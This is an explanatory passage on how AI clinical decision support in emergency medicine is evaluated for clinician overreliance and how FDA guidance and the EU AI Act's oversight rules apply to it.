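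Evaluations with real patients are still uncommon in emergency medicine. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to February 2025. Of the 20 studies with relevant information, eight evaluated a system live or prospectively, seven tested one only on old records and one used a simulation. Tests on old records can measure an AI's accuracy, but not whether a doctor would notice its mistakes. The review also found that successful adoption depended more consistently on how well the system fit into clinicians' work and records than on the algorithm's performance alone.

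Once a system is in use, its logs can record whether a doctor opened the advice, how long she looked at it, whether she followed it and how many patients were waiting. They can show that advice is going unread, as they did when doctors stopped opening SHAKED. A hospital could also randomly assign two versions of an explanation to different shifts and check whether the difference between them depends on how crowded the department is. But crowding is not random, since a crowded evening may also bring different patients and more tired staff.

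A hospital can measure overreliance from its logs only if it finds out which recommendations were wrong. Reviewing only the cases where the doctor disagreed with the AI would miss every error she followed. The hospital has to review a random sample, including cases where both agreed, and trace patients who went home. To estimate an overreliance rate of 40% to within 10 percentage points, reviewers need about 92 wrong recommendations. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they would have to review more than 1,800 cases.

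Monitoring has to continue because both the AI and its users change. If doctors overrule the AI less often after a year, the AI may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking its advice. Only the reviewed sample can show which of these happened.

### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some decision-support software. Its guidance is not binding, but manufacturers seeking approval have good reason to follow it. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) covers tests of whether people can use a device safely. The agency revised it in August 2026, mainly by updating definitions and documentation. Research Collective, a consultancy, says the overall process is largely unchanged since 2016.

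In the 2016 text, the FDA asked for a final test with people who represent the intended users, under conditions that reflect actual use. The test should include distractions and multitasking where these might affect users. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait an hour, a day or longer so they have time to forget some of it. Testers should observe performance instead of relying on opinions, and must not ask participants to think aloud. These recommendations address several of the distortions described above.

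The recommended minimum is 15 participants from each user group, which is suitable for finding design faults. If a fault affects one user in ten, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it. But 15 is far too few to measure overreliance. If each participant saw one wrong recommendation and six of the 15 followed it, the true rate of overreliance could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%.

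Since 1 August 2026, the FDA has also applied new guidance on how much of this evidence manufacturers should submit. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, FDA officials describe a program that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface, users and labelling unchanged, it needs to submit only a short summary and a statement that the change does not affect how people use the device. That is reasonable for buttons and menus, but a more accurate algorithm may lead people to check its output less, and its remaining errors may differ from those users have learned to catch. A manufacturer should consider both possibilities before making that statement.

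The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, also addresses time pressure. Under US law, some software for health professionals does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on it. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition because the user is unlikely to have enough time for the review. Such software can still be marketed, but as a device under FDA oversight. The doctor's AI would be a device anyway, because it analyses an ECG trace.

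The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, and it cites a single 2004 conference paper for this. The results from the alien puzzles support this for advice that people see before answering. But the trauma teams ignored many of their program's prompts, which shows that urgency can also lead people to neglect advice. A larger gap is that the rule considers how urgent the decision is but not how busy the user is. In one of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device, the program lists treatments for kidney failure and the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". On a crowded ward, that expectation may be wrong even if the decision could wait until the next day.

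The same guidance recommends that developers present the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available, much like a short cue backed by a fuller explanation. It also recommends telling users when input data are missing or corrupted. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to check whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation in practice.

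### Rules in the European Union

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, which could help a hospital monitor how its staff use the advice.

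These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, it delays the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and by 12 months for products covered by Annex I, so the rules will apply from December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, so the dispatch room's AI would face the earlier date. The doctor's AI, as a medical device, would normally face the later one.

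Article 14 does not specify a test, a number of participants or a level of workload. A developer could add a warning about automation bias and a button for overruling the AI, and then argue that people can oversee the system. An experiment that varies workload would show much better than a description of the interface whether people can do so with fourteen patients waiting.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus weakened it. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), developers and organisations that use AI must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. A hospital might meet this duty with a general course, but better evidence supports having staff practise on cases in which the hospital's own system fails. The results would also show which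 errors staff still miss.
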